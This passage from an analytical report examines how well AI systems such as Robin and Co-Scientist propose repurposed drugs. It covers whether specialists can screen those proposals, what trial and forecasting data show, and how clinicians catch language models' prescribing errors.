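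Given the name of the disease, Robin formulated questions, reviewed 151 papers and listed ten mechanisms that might cause it, each with a laboratory test. A model acting as judge selected a test of phagocytosis in the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the light-sensing cells that swallows and digests the material they shed. If the layer does this badly, waste builds up, so a drug that makes it swallow more might help. Robin then reviewed about 400 papers on this idea and proposed 30 existing compounds, and Falcon wrote a report on the strengths and limitations of each.

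The judge ranked the 30 candidates by comparing pairs. There are 435 possible pairs, of which Robin used 300 chosen at random. It then fitted a Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which gives each candidate i a strength wᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

This is the same relationship as in the Elo formula, with w equal to 10^(R/400), but Robin estimates all the strengths together, so the order of the matches makes no difference.

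Researchers tested the top five candidates, and one, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. This compound inhibits ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's skeleton. Robin suggested measuring which genes the compound switches on, and Finch detected a threefold increase in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of the cell. Robin then proposed more drugs, and researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

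Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold (by 650%), while a human scientist who analysed the experiment found a 1.75-fold increase (75%). Both analyses showed that the drug had an effect. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two methods as similar, except that the scientist also subtracted background signal, which they say was minimal, so most of the gap remains unexplained. Robin can run Finch ten times on the same data and look for a consensus, which protects against an odd choice in one run. But this won't catch a mistake that all ten runs share, much as Hsu's several checkers could all miss the same error.

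It is also uncertain whether ripasudil is more effective than Y-27632. The researchers tested each compound at the highest concentration suggested in the literature, which was 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 micromolar for Y-27632. Ripasudil may have had a larger effect only because its concentration was five times as high. The team says a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

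### Which steps did people perform?

In FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) wrote that people carried out the physical experiments but that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". The preprint suggests that people and AI shared the intellectual work more evenly. People chose the disease, found the drug concentrations in the literature and worked out the detailed protocol, which Robin could not yet write. They also aligned the raw gene-sequencing data before Finch analysed it, and Finch relied heavily on specialists' instructions.

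Researchers also changed the test. Robin had proposed feeding the cells fragments of photoreceptors, which they swallow in the eye, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because these were available. The substitution was reasonable, but making it took scientific judgement, because a drug that helps cells swallow beads might not help them as much with photoreceptor fragments.

The two accounts differ on how many drugs the researchers tested. The preprint describes five candidates in the first round and ten in the second, while Rodriques and colleagues say the first round also had ten. The preprint lists working concentrations for 21 compounds, which fits two rounds of ten (one candidate was a pair of compounds) better than five and ten. Robin's success rate is therefore at least two in 15 or two in 20, depending on which account is right. Both successes inhibit the same enzyme, so a strict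 reader might count them as one idea.

There is better evidence that Robin saves reading time. According to AACR, the team estimated that it cut the work needed to reach a testable proposal from more than 300 hours to less than two. The 300-hour figure is plausible for a newcomer, who would need about 275 hours to read 550 papers at half an hour each. A retina specialist already knows much of this literature and would save less time.

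Co-Scientist was less autonomous by design. Scientists wrote the goals, and experts picked the candidates and helped choose the cell lines, even for the second list that the system had ranked without their feedback. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the journal's papers on both systems, reports that both teams want a scientist to always be involved.

### How consistent are specialists?

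The case for drug therapy depends on specialists being able to recognise a good proposal. FutureHouse collected rare data on this while building Robin's judge. It asked experts to choose between pairs of drug proposals and used their choices to write the judge's instructions. When FutureHouse showed the same pairs again, the model repeated its choice in 88% of cases, and the experts repeated theirs in only 61%.

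A 61% match is low, because someone who tossed a coin each time would match their earlier choice 50% of the time. Suppose that in every pair an expert prefers one proposal and picks it with probability q, independently each time. The chance of making the same choice twice is then q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.61 when q is about 0.73. The expert would therefore go against their own preference about one time in four.

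This is probably less of a problem for screening than it sounds. All of the proposals came from Robin's literature search, so many of the pairs may have been hard to choose between, and an expert who wavers between two sensible drugs may still reject a toxic one every time. But oncologists faced the same kind of difficult choice with Co-Scientist's thirty top-ranked candidates. Another panel, or the same panel a month later, might have chosen a different five for laboratory testing.

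The model's greater consistency doesn't make it a better judge of drugs, since a judge that always preferred the longer proposal would be 100% consistent. Ghareeb and colleagues also report that on average 7.25 of the model's top ten were in the experts' top ten. If there were 30 candidates, random selection would give an average overlap of 3.3. This shows that the model had learned to imitate the experts' taste, which was the purpose of its instructions. If the experts favour fashionable mechanisms, the model will rank them highly too.

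### What would other choices have achieved?

Three of the five drugs were active, but this means little unless we know how many of five drugs chosen another way would have been active. If 40% of the drugs in a collection inhibit leukaemia cells at the concentrations tested, five picked at random would include at least three active ones about 32% of the time. If only 10% of the drugs were active, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Gottweis and colleagues did not measure this percentage, so their result could be close to luck or strong evidence of skill.

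In another comparison with experts, biomedical experts wrote down their best guess at a solution for each of 15 research goals, and Co-Scientist entered these guesses in its tournament. The system's own hypotheses eventually ranked higher. But the model again judged the tournament, and nobody tested both sets of ideas in the laboratory.

*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) made such a laboratory comparison on a very small scale. Liver fibrosis is the scarring that follows long-term liver damage. The team asked Co-Scientist for targets among the proteins that control which genes a cell can use, and it suggested histone deacetylases (HDACs), DNMT1 and BRD4. One of the scientists, Gary Peltz, read the literature and picked two more, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4. The team then tested drugs against all five in organoids, tiny clusters of human cells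 that reproduce some of the liver's structure. Drugs against HDACs and BRD4 reduced the scarring without harming the cells. The DNMT1 drug was toxic and did not work, and the drugs against Peltz's two targets did not work either.

Two of the system's three targets worked, and neither of Peltz's two did. If two of the five targets were going to work no matter who proposed them, both would be among the system's three by chance 30% of the time. The comparison was also uneven, because experts had selected the system's targets from its top-ranked ideas, while Peltz worked alone. The team also tested three drugs against BRD4 but only one against each of Peltz's targets, although this made no difference because all three BRD4 drugs worked.

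Organoid results may also conflict with results from mice. Peltz chose EZH2 partly because drugs that inhibit it had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models. If those drugs fail in organoids, either the mice or the organoids are misleading, and the experiment can't show which better predicts how patients will respond. Guan and colleagues argue that human organoids avoid differences between species, which is a good reason to prefer them but doesn't prove that they are the better predictor.

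Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, used GPT-4, an older and simpler model, without any tournament. They asked it for pairs of cheap, approved drugs that would kill a line of breast cancer cells, spare a line of non-cancerous breast cells and work better together than alone. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs, including a cholesterol drug with one for alcoholism, and an antifungal drug with one for high blood pressure. The team scored each pair by how much its effect exceeded that of the stronger drug alone. Five of the 12 had positive scores, and three of those scored higher than the positive controls, which were pairs of established cancer drugs.

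The control pairs were easy to beat. The better one scored only 1.02, against 4.83 for the best of GPT-4's pairs. It combined doxorubicin with cyclophosphamide, which does little in a dish of breast cells because the liver has to convert it into its active form. GPT-4 had chosen the controls, and the researchers acknowledge that it might have been wiser to choose them themselves. Random pairs of approved drugs would have made a more informative comparison.

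The team then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for more drug pairs. Three of the four new pairs had positive scores, compared with five of the 12 in the first round. The model had in a sense learned from the experiment, but all four pairs recombined drugs from the first round, most of which had proved toxic to the cancer cells on their own. A graduate student with the same results might have made similar choices. More encouragingly, all three of the earlier pairs that the team retested had positive scores again, so the first results were not just noise.

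In the same experiment, whether a drug counted as a hit often depended on the dose. Of the 18 drugs in GPT-4's first pairs, 12 were toxic to the cancer cells and 11 to the non-cancerous ones. When the researchers excluded the highest concentration, 25 micromolar, those numbers fell to six and eight. Including that concentration therefore doubled the number of drugs that seemed to work, and at lower concentrations more of the drugs harmed the non-cancerous cells than the cancerous ones.

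A fair test of Co-Scientist would put its choices, an expert's choices and random drugs through the same assay, at doses fixed in advance, without telling the laboratory which was which. It would have to be much larger than any of these experiments, because detecting a difference between hit rates of 60% and 30% at the usual standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power) would take about 42 drugs per group. This is feasible in cell lines, since a well-equipped laboratory can screen thousands of compounds. But such a laboratory could also test all 2,300 approved drugs without using a model, which is a reason for caution about the whole approach. Language models have more to offer where each test is slow, as in organoids, or where there are too many possible combinations to test them all.

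### How new were the proposals?

Novelty matters because an expert who has worked on a disease for twenty years gains nothing from being told about a drug they already know. The two teams' claims are also easiest to dispute on novelty, because a proposal can be new in one respect and old in several others.

Binimetinib had already performed disappointingly in a phase II leukaemia trial before Co-Scientist suggested it. Gottweis and colleagues answer that the system proposed using the drug differently, by giving it at the start of treatment, without genetic profiling, in the hope of making the cancer more sensitive to chemotherapy. This is a real difference, and an oncologist might find the proposal worth testing. But the laboratory experiment measured only whether binimetinib alone inhibits leukaemia cells, which is the less original part of the idea.

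The liver fibrosis targets are open to a similar objection. Gottweis and colleagues describe them as novel, but other researchers had reported in 2015 that JQ1, one of the three BRD4 drugs in the study, reduces liver fibrosis in mice. The team's strongest reply would be that nobody had shown that these drugs work in human organoids, or that they also help liver cells regenerate there. That makes the experiment new, although the idea of targeting BRD4 to treat fibrosis was about ten years old.

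The Robin preprint states that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. It also acknowledges that others had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina, and that Robin's literature search had found a paper in which Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in human retinal cells. Eye researchers also knew ripasudil well. *Rho-Kinase Inhibitors for the Treatment of Refractory Diabetic Macular Oedema*, a review of the literature up to 2021, used the drug's name as a search term. *RPE With ROCK-Mediated Epithelial-Mesenchymal Transition as a Key Contributor of Subretinal Fibrosis*, another laboratory study, found that ripasudil suppressed genes linked to scarring in cells from the same layer of the retina.

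These uses concern other diseases or other processes, so they don't contradict the narrow claim, but they show how small the final inference was. If ROCK inhibitors help retinal cells to swallow waste, and failure to do so contributes to dry macular degeneration, then an approved ROCK inhibitor for the eye is a natural candidate. Ghareeb and colleagues more or less accept this description. They present Robin's achievement as combining insights already in the literature, and point out that such connections often take people years. The action of the cancer drug dabrafenib, for example, was well understood by 2010, but researchers discovered only a decade later that it can protect hearing.

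Google makes a comparable claim for a different liver disease, in which fat and inflammation damage the organ. Co-Scientist suggested that a protein complex called the NLRP3 inflammasome explains why a recently approved drug, resmetirom, helps only some patients. Google DeepMind's *Accelerating discovery of liver disease mechanisms* (2026) says that nobody had previously put this connection together into "a single, actionable explanation". That could be true even if others had already published every part of the explanation.

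Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it can present an idea as new when earlier work on it is behind a paywall. It also has access to few negative results, because researchers often don't publish them. A drug that several laboratories have tried and abandoned without publishing may therefore look promising and original. A specialist who has heard about those failures at conferences can quickly spot the problem, which is one of the better reasons to have specialists screen the list.

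By the time *Nature* published *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) in May 2026, FutureHouse was emphasising another compound, KL001, which acts on the cell's daily clock. As far as the team knows, nobody had proposed it for macular degeneration before. The team also reports validation in primary human retinal cells, which resemble those in the eye more closely than the standard cell line it used at first. KL001 has a better claim to novelty than ripasudil, but nobody has ever taken it, whereas doctors have years of experience using ripasudil in patients' eyes. A retina specialist with money for only one trial might therefore reasonably choose ripasudil.

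## Does a specialist's approval predict that a drug will work?

When oncologists pick a drug from a model's short list, they judge it worth testing in the laboratory. Most drugs that get this far never become treatments, even if they kill cancer cells in a dish. The oncologists' approval is more useful if the drugs they pick often pass later tests, and if specialists can tell in advance which ones will.

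### The tests that follow

After a specialist first reviews a drug, researchers test it on cells and then usually on animals, to see whether it is toxic and whether it seems to help. They then run phase I trials in people, mainly to find side effects and a safe dose. In phase II trials they look for early evidence that the drug works, and in phase III trials they compare it with existing treatment in more patients, normally assigned at random. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviews the results.

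*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates how long each stage of drug development takes, what it costs and how many drugs pass it, using data from 2000 to 2018. It treats cell and animal tests as one stage. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives newer pass rates, for 2014 to 2023, from the data company Citeline.

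| Stage | Average length | Average cost per drug (2018 dollars) | Pass rate, 2000–2018 | Pass rate, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's first look | Minutes to hours | Specialists' time | – | – |
| Cell and animal tests | 31 months | $11.8 million | 68% | – |
| Phase I (about 50 people per trial) | 28 months | $7.1 million | 60% | 47% |
| Phase II (about 235 people) | 34 months | $21.0 million | 36% | 28% |
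| Phase III (about 630 people) | 38 months | $89.3 million | 66% | 55% |
| FDA review | 16 months | $2.6 million | 88% | 92% |

Multiplying the older pass rates gives a drug entering formal cell and animal testing an 8.5% chance of reaching the market, with 4.1% for cancer drugs and 13.9% for eye drugs. A compound that has passed a single test in a dish is probably not yet ready for formal testing, so its chances are lower. Chancellor's newer estimate of the chance of approval for a drug entering phase I is 6.7%, compared with 12.5% from the older rates, though the two estimates use different data.

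Because the stages overlap, Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that the whole sequence takes a little under ten years. It may take longer now. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), the trials in people alone took 10 years on average in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before.

A company spends about $173 million on a drug that passes every stage, but $879 million per approved drug after counting failures and the cost of tying up money during development. In *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) estimated a median cost of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion. The mean is higher because some drugs cost far more than the rest.

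Some of the drugs that drop out of human trials might have worked. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) attributes 77% of failures in these trials to biological causes such as toxicity or lack of effect. The rest includes business decisions and undisclosed reasons. The team uses the 77% figure to argue that animal tests predict human results poorly, and some of its members belong to groups that campaign against animal testing.

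### What a repurposed drug can skip

A drug that doctors already prescribe can often go straight to phase II. *Current Status of Baricitinib as a Repurposed Therapy for COVID-19*, a review of one such drug, describes the advantage as skipping the preclinical stage and the first safety studies. In the estimates by Sertkaya and colleagues, this saves about four of the ten years of development, but only $19 million of the $132 million that a successful drug costs up to approval. The repurposed drug still has to pass phase II, where most candidates fail, and phase III, which costs the most.

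The shortcut also depends on using the drug in a similar way. Ripasudil, which the Robin system proposed for macular degeneration, is an eye drop for glaucoma. Glaucoma drops act near the front of the eye, but macular degeneration damages the back. Delivering a useful dose there might require an injection or a stronger drop, and either would raise new safety questions.

Repurposing has a mixed record. *Old drugs, new challenges* counts 898 trials of 182 repurposed drugs in cancer and judges the results "below expectations". Many candidates, such as the diabetes drug metformin, have been tested for years without a clear answer.

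Results look better in rare diseases. Nijim, Korsunska and colleagues (2025), in *Rare Disease Drug Repurposing*, surveyed American patient organisations about 94 repurposing projects. Five had led to FDA approval and 18 to unapproved ("off-label") use with some published evidence of benefit. The organisations had abandoned 13, and the other 58 were unfinished. The success rate across all patient organisations is probably lower, because those that replied had more money than those that did not and were more likely to mention repurposing on their websites.

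### How well do cells and animals predict patients?

*Computationally predicting clinical drug combination efficacy with cancer cell line screens* used tests on cancer cells to predict how well treatments would do in past clinical trials. For patients who had never taken a cancer drug, the predictions matched the results moderately well (a correlation of 0.60), though they tended to overestimate how well the treatments worked. For patients who had already had treatment, the predictions did not match the results. This weakens the suggestion that binimetinib might suit heavily pretreated leukaemia patients, because good results in cell tests seem to be least informative for such patients.

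Animal tests have a similar problem. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) followed treatments for at least ten years after their first animal study. Half reached any human study and 40% reached a randomised trial, but only 5% were approved.

The same team found 86% agreement between positive results in animals and in people, which seems to conflict with the 5%. This may be because the human studies included small early ones, and a good result on a secondary measure could count as positive. A treatment can do well by that standard and still be far from approval.

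AI systems that learn from laboratory results share these weaknesses. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents tests for AI research systems and acknowledges that the definitive check is often delayed or unavailable. In those cases, the tests have to grade answers on a substitute, such as a laboratory measurement instead of benefit in a living body.

### Two arthritis drugs and a new virus

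Baricitinib and hydroxychloroquine both treat rheumatoid arthritis. In early 2020, the case for trying each against COVID-19 was reasonable and much the same. Either drug might hinder the virus and also calm the inflammation that made patients dangerously ill.

BenevolentAI, a company in London, began its search in January 2020. It used a knowledge graph rather than a language model in the current sense. The graph was a database linking drugs, proteins, genes and diseases, and machine learning had extracted many of the links from papers. According to *The AI-Assisted Identification and Clinical Efficacy of Baricitinib*, scientists queried the graph repeatedly, using what they found to decide what to ask next. In *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19*, Smith, Oechsle and colleagues (2021), who worked for the company, also describe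 the search as combining software and human expertise.

The company proposed baricitinib in February 2020. Doctors already knew that the drug blocks JAK1 and JAK2, two enzymes that pass on inflammatory signals. The company's less obvious idea was that the drug might also block AAK1, an enzyme that helps the virus get into cells. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* reports that laboratory tests later confirmed that baricitinib acts on AAK1 and two related enzymes.

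A large randomised trial, ACTT-2, first supported using baricitinib with the antiviral remdesivir, and the FDA authorised emergency use. The British RECOVERY trial then tested baricitinib in 8,156 hospital patients between February and December 2021. *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* reports that 514 of 4,148 patients given the drug (12.4%) died within 28 days, compared with 546 of 4,008 given usual care alone (13.6%). This is about one fewer death for every 81 patients treated.

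No doctor could have noticed an effect this small while treating patients. In two groups of 50 patients, about six deaths would be expected with the drug and seven without it. A trial would need nearly 12,000 patients per group, more than RECOVERY had, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a simple comparison of death rates. The RECOVERY investigators also pooled their data with earlier trials, which makes the evidence for baricitinib stronger than it would be from one trial alone.

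The trials also only partly tested the original idea, because a count of deaths can't show whether blocking AAK1 helped. Patients may have benefited only because baricitinib calmed their inflammation, and a rheumatologist could have suggested using it for that without a knowledge graph.

Hydroxychloroquine had at least as much support at first. Laboratories reported early in 2020 that it stopped the virus in cells, and the FDA authorised emergency use in March. The agency withdrew the authorisation in June, the same month that the RECOVERY trial's investigators announced that the drug did not help. *Current COVID-19 treatments*, a review, reports that 27.0% of 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of 3,155 on usual care. The difference could be due to chance, but a large benefit was very unlikely.

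*Efficacy and Safety of Hydroxychloroquine for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* combined 13 other trials, with 18,540 patients, and also found no benefit. Serious adverse events were about a quarter more common with the drug. Some people hoped that the drug would work if patients took it before they needed a hospital. In *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine*, 7 of 190 patients given the drug at this earlier stage went into hospital or died, compared with 6 of 194 on usual care. Those on the drug recovered sooner, in a median of seven days instead of nine, but they knew what they were taking, and their hope that it would work may explain some of the difference.

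The mistake took up the time of many research teams. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* found 63 trials of hydroxychloroquine or its close relative chloroquine that were potentially eligible for its analysis in 2020 alone. L, the loss when a bad suggestion passes in this report's earlier formula, would have to include the work of all those teams and their missed chance to test other drugs.

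Baricitinib is also the exception. According to *The future of pharmacology and therapeutics of the arachidonic acid cascade*, researchers moved more than 100 existing drugs into COVID-19 trials in 2020 and 2021. Presumably someone with relevant knowledge had thought each one plausible enough to test. Only four, fewer than one in 25, received FDA approval or emergency authorisation, though the FDA's standard is strict and guidelines recommended another 15 for off-label use.

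### Can experts forecast trial results?

Specialists might still be able to tell the better candidates from the worse. Jonathan Kimmelman, who studies the ethics of medical research at McGill University, has tested this with colleagues by asking experts for the probability that a trial will succeed and then waiting for the result. They score the answers with the Brier score, the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

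where the outcome is 1 if the trial succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, collected 1,217 forecasts about 25 randomised trials from 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma. Half the specialists first practised on five finished trials and learned how well they had done. The practice made no clear difference, as the trained group scored 0.21 and the others 0.22. Both groups did better than if they had answered 50% every time. This surprised the team because earlier research had suggested that experts could not predict which treatments would succeed.

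The team also measured how well the experts ranked the trials. Given one successful and one unsuccessful trial, the untrained group gave the successful one a higher forecast about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So oncologists have some ability to predict which drugs will work, but much less than their confidence in a meeting might suggest.

Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked lead investigators to forecast the success of their own trials, which they should know more about than outsiders do. The investigators gave their trials a 60% chance of success on average. Results were available for 104 trials, and 43% succeeded. The investigators' Brier score was 0.25, no better than if they had answered 50% every time.

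Yet these investigators ranked trials fairly well, giving a successful trial a higher forecast than an unsuccessful one about 76% of the time. Their main fault was optimism, and they were even worse at judging practical matters. On average, they gave a 72% chance that data collection would finish on schedule, but it did so in only 13% of trials. Only one in six of the investigators contacted replied, so the sample may not be typical.

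Overestimating how likely drugs are to work does little harm when a specialist is choosing five of thirty for a laboratory to test, because only their ranking matters. The error matters more in deciding whether any of the thirty deserves a trial.

Kimmelman, Mandel and Benjamin (2023), in *Predicting clinical trial results*, reviewed five of these studies. They conclude that individual experts are often uninformative, but their forecasts often have some predictive value, especially when several are combined. A panel of oncologists should therefore screen a model's proposals better than one oncologist would.

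All of these forecasts were about treatments that had already reached a trial, so funders and ethics committees had removed the hopeless ones. A specialist reading raw proposals from a model has an easier job, because some of the proposals will be obviously bad. The studies show that experts are poor at choosing among good candidates, but they didn't test how well experts reject bad ones.

Asking a model to judge the proposals instead would not remove the difficulty. *Accelerating Drug Repurposing with AI* tested four models, all now old, on 40 repurposing ideas. The models were more accurate on ten benchmark cases than on the 30 from an analysis of biological pathways. They judged each idea by the published literature. In the spring of 2020, the same method would have found many hopeful papers on hydroxychloroquine, which later failed in trials as a treatment for COVID-19.

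David Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, has suggested why prediction is so hard for both people and machines. In an interview reported in *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026), he said that predicting a protein's structure is perhaps one thousandth of the kinds of problem in drug discovery. "We're sort of like a toddler in the language of biology," he said. Lilly invests in specialised models, so it stands to gain from the view that general ones fall short, but the forecasting studies are consistent with his description.

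### From a good idea to a good result

In 2025, Chenglei Si and colleagues measured how ratings of research ideas change after researchers carry them out. They randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea from either an expert or a language model, and each researcher spent more than 100 hours on it. Beforehand, reviewers had rated the model's ideas more novel than the experts'. Other reviewers then read the finished papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure, and the model's lead disappeared.

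The experiment was about language processing, a field of computer science where researchers can try an idea in a few weeks, so it is only indirect evidence about drugs. It suggests that people reading an idea for the first time favour what models are good at, such as an original-sounding rationale, and miss faults that appear only when the work is done. If anything, the drop would probably be larger in medicine, where a rationale depends on more biology that nobody understands well.

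### What has happened in patients?

The results for Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs and Robin's macular degeneration drugs come from cells, so they can't show whether a language model's proposals help patients. Trials provide some evidence about AI in drug development more generally. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares drugs that small companies developed with and without AI. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-assisted drugs passed phase I, a substantially higher share than of the others. In phase II, the two groups did about equally well, and too few drugs had finished phase III to compare.

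This is roughly consistent with AI helping chemists design safer molecules with better properties, but not yet helping much in choosing what to aim them at. For most of the drugs in the comparison, developers used AI to design a molecule, typically against a target that biologists already knew. Only a small share involved using AI to choose which disease or patients to treat, the task closest to what Co-Scientist does. The sample was small, and companies that use AI may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to AI.

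Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a disease it wasn't approved to treat, so a model's suggestion can reach a patient much sooner than a trial would allow. Nijim and colleagues report that 20% to 32% of American prescriptions are off-label. A patient who has run out of options can ask a model for ideas, take one to a willing doctor, and start treatment within days.

One patient's recovery after taking a drug that a model suggested shows little about the model. Suppose 1,000 patients each try a drug that a model suggested, none of the drugs works, and 5% of the patients would have recovered anyway. Fifty patients will then recover, and newspapers and medical journals will report some of those cases but few of the other 950. Many desperate patients also change several treatments at once, so even an honest doctor may credit the wrong one.

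A single case is more convincing if the disease almost never improves by itself, or if the patient gets worse after stopping the drug and better after restarting it. Very rare diseases may never have enough patients for a large trial, so Nijim and colleagues accepted published case reports as evidence of efficacy. That standard is sensible for deciding what to try next on a dying patient, but too weak to support a success rate for language models.

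### The value of saying no

People who value quick screening can accept nearly all of this. They reply that a specialist only has to rule out enough of the drugs that won't work, without recognising the one that will. Chancellor argues similarly about the whole industry, saying that each well-judged early stop "should be heralded as a sign of progress" because it frees money for better candidates.

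Specialists' approval can lower the cost of finding a drug that works. Suppose that 20% of a list of candidates would succeed in a phase II trial, and that each trial costs $21 million, the average in the table. Testing every candidate would cost $105 million per success. Suppose instead that specialists approve the third they rank highest, and that they rank candidates as well as the oncologists in the forecasting study did. If their ratings of good and bad drugs follow bell curves of equal width, about 34% of the approved drugs would succeed, at about $63 million per success. Two-thirds of the approved drugs would still fail, but a few hours of reading would have cut the cost per success by about 40%.

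The saving per success comes entirely from the specialists' skill at ranking. If they rejected two-thirds of the list at random, total spending would fall, but each success would still cost $105 million. An institute therefore can't show that its screening works better than chance by reporting how much it saved by rejecting proposals.

The industry's record is less encouraging than the arithmetic. Companies now test for signs of benefit in phase I and stop weak drugs there, and the phase I pass rate has fallen from over 75% in 2006–08 to under 40%. Stopping the right drugs should raise the pass rates in phases II and III, but those have fallen too. Chancellor suggests this may be because the easier diseases already have good drugs, so the remaining targets are harder. If so, early stopping may have helped, but not enough to offset the added difficulty.

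A quick check is better at ruling drugs out than at confirming them, because a rejection can be based on a known fact, such as a dangerous interaction. But a drug rejected for a known danger can still be useful. Manufacturers withdrew thalidomide because it caused birth defects, and any quick safety screen would have rejected it. Doctors now use it, with strict precautions, for leprosy and for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

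In the example above, the specialists would also discard 44% of the drugs that would have worked. This hardly matters for a common disease with hundreds of candidates, because a model can always propose more and the laboratory can test only a few. For a rare disease with three plausible drugs, the harm to patients from discarding the one that works could far outweigh the benefit of running fewer tests.

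## Do clinicians catch a model's mistakes in prescribing for individual patients?

Most prescribing involves known uses of drugs. A doctor may need to choose another drug, and its dose, for a patient with high blood pressure and weak kidneys who already takes eight. A model can answer in seconds, or check the whole list for problems. The doctor then has a few minutes to decide whether the answer is right for this patient.

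A model can make an error of commission, by recommending something harmful, or an error of omission, by leaving out something the patient needs. Clinicians can look up a harmful recommendation because it is in front of them, but to notice an omission they have to think of the missing item themselves.

### What a quick check can find

A pharmacist can check in minutes whether a drug interacts with the patient's other drugs, whether the patient has a condition that makes it unsafe (a contraindication), whether the dose suits the patient's age and kidneys, and whether a guideline recommends it. These checks are quick because other people have already worked out the answers and written them down. But no reference book shows whether the patient's record is complete, why another doctor chose an unusual dose, or what the patient wants from treatment.

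Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) found in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* that most of a model's mistakes involved this missing context. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the records of 277 patients in north-west England and asked it to find problems with their drugs. A clinician marked its answers. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and 12 of the 71 who had none. But it found all the right problems and proposed the right remedy for only 71 of the 206. Counting the 59 patients it correctly did not flag, it was fully correct for 46.9% of the 277.

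The team sorted 178 failures into five groups. The table's last column is a rough judgement about who could spot each example quickly, not a finding of the study.

| What went wrong | Failures | Example | Who could spot it quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted without enough information | 51 | Withhold methotrexate because it interacts with a painkiller, without asking the specialist | Anyone who knows why the patient takes it |
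| Applied a guideline without considering the patient | 49 | Restart four heart drugs in a frail woman of 80 | Her own doctor |
| Misunderstood how British doctors prescribe | 30 | Stop one of two ramipril tablets that together make up the intended dose | A British pharmacist |
| Stated a false fact | 25 | An angina drug, Monomil XL, contains the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel | Anyone who looks it up |
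| Chose an unsafe route to a sensible goal | 23 | Stop amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it slowly | A pharmacist or experienced doctor |

A drug database would catch only the 25 false facts, 14% of the total. A doctor who knows the patient might notice many of the other mistakes even faster. The frail woman had stopped her four heart drugs nine months earlier, and whoever agreed to that would recognize the model's mistake at once. A pharmacist reading her record in another building might not. A quick check therefore depends partly on knowing the patient, as well as knowing about drugs.

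A clinician judged that 92% of the model's failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm if somebody had followed the advice. One could have caused severe harm, because the model recommended stopping verapamil at once without accounting for the fact that the drug was controlling the patient's heart rate. The model had no access to reference books or doctors' free-text notes, which put it at a disadvantage. Its average score was 0.83 out of 1 for patients taking four or fewer drugs, but 0.65 for those taking 15 or more. Its advice therefore most needs checking for patients on many drugs, for whom a doctor would most like help.

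The clinician saw the model's answer while reviewing each record, so their judgement may not have been fully independent. Normand and colleagues ran the model ten more times on each patient and found that it often changed its answer for patients it had first left alone. They calculated from this that a new run would match the clinician's verdicts on who had a problem about 88% of the time, compared with 96% for the original run. The team attributes the gap to anchoring, meaning that the first answer a person sees pulls their judgement towards it. The perfect record on patients with problems is therefore probably slightly overstated.

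### Pharmacists with and without a model

The most encouraging results come from routine prescriptions. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), two junior pharmacists in Shanghai reviewed the same 213 prescriptions. For each prescription, one worked alone and the other had help from Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Senior pharmacists had found fault with 62 of the prescriptions. The juniors missed 28 of these when working alone and only one when they had the model's comments. Average review time fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12, not counting the time the model took to run.

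The study also gives direct evidence that pharmacists catch a model's mistakes. On its own, the model flagged all 62 faulty prescriptions but also 15 good ones. With the model's help, the pharmacists wrongly flagged only five good prescriptions, so they must have rejected at least ten of its false alarms. They rejected only one correct alarm. Each alarm came with the relevant text from the drug's package insert, which made it easy to check. Supplying those inserts to the model had also cut the share of prescriptions on which it made false statements from 19.7% to 4.7%.

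This checking was easy, however. In 51 of the 62 faulty prescriptions, the drug did not fit the recorded diagnosis, which a pharmacist can confirm by reading the insert. The sample contained no serious interactions or confirmed contraindications, so the study can't show how the pair would have handled those.

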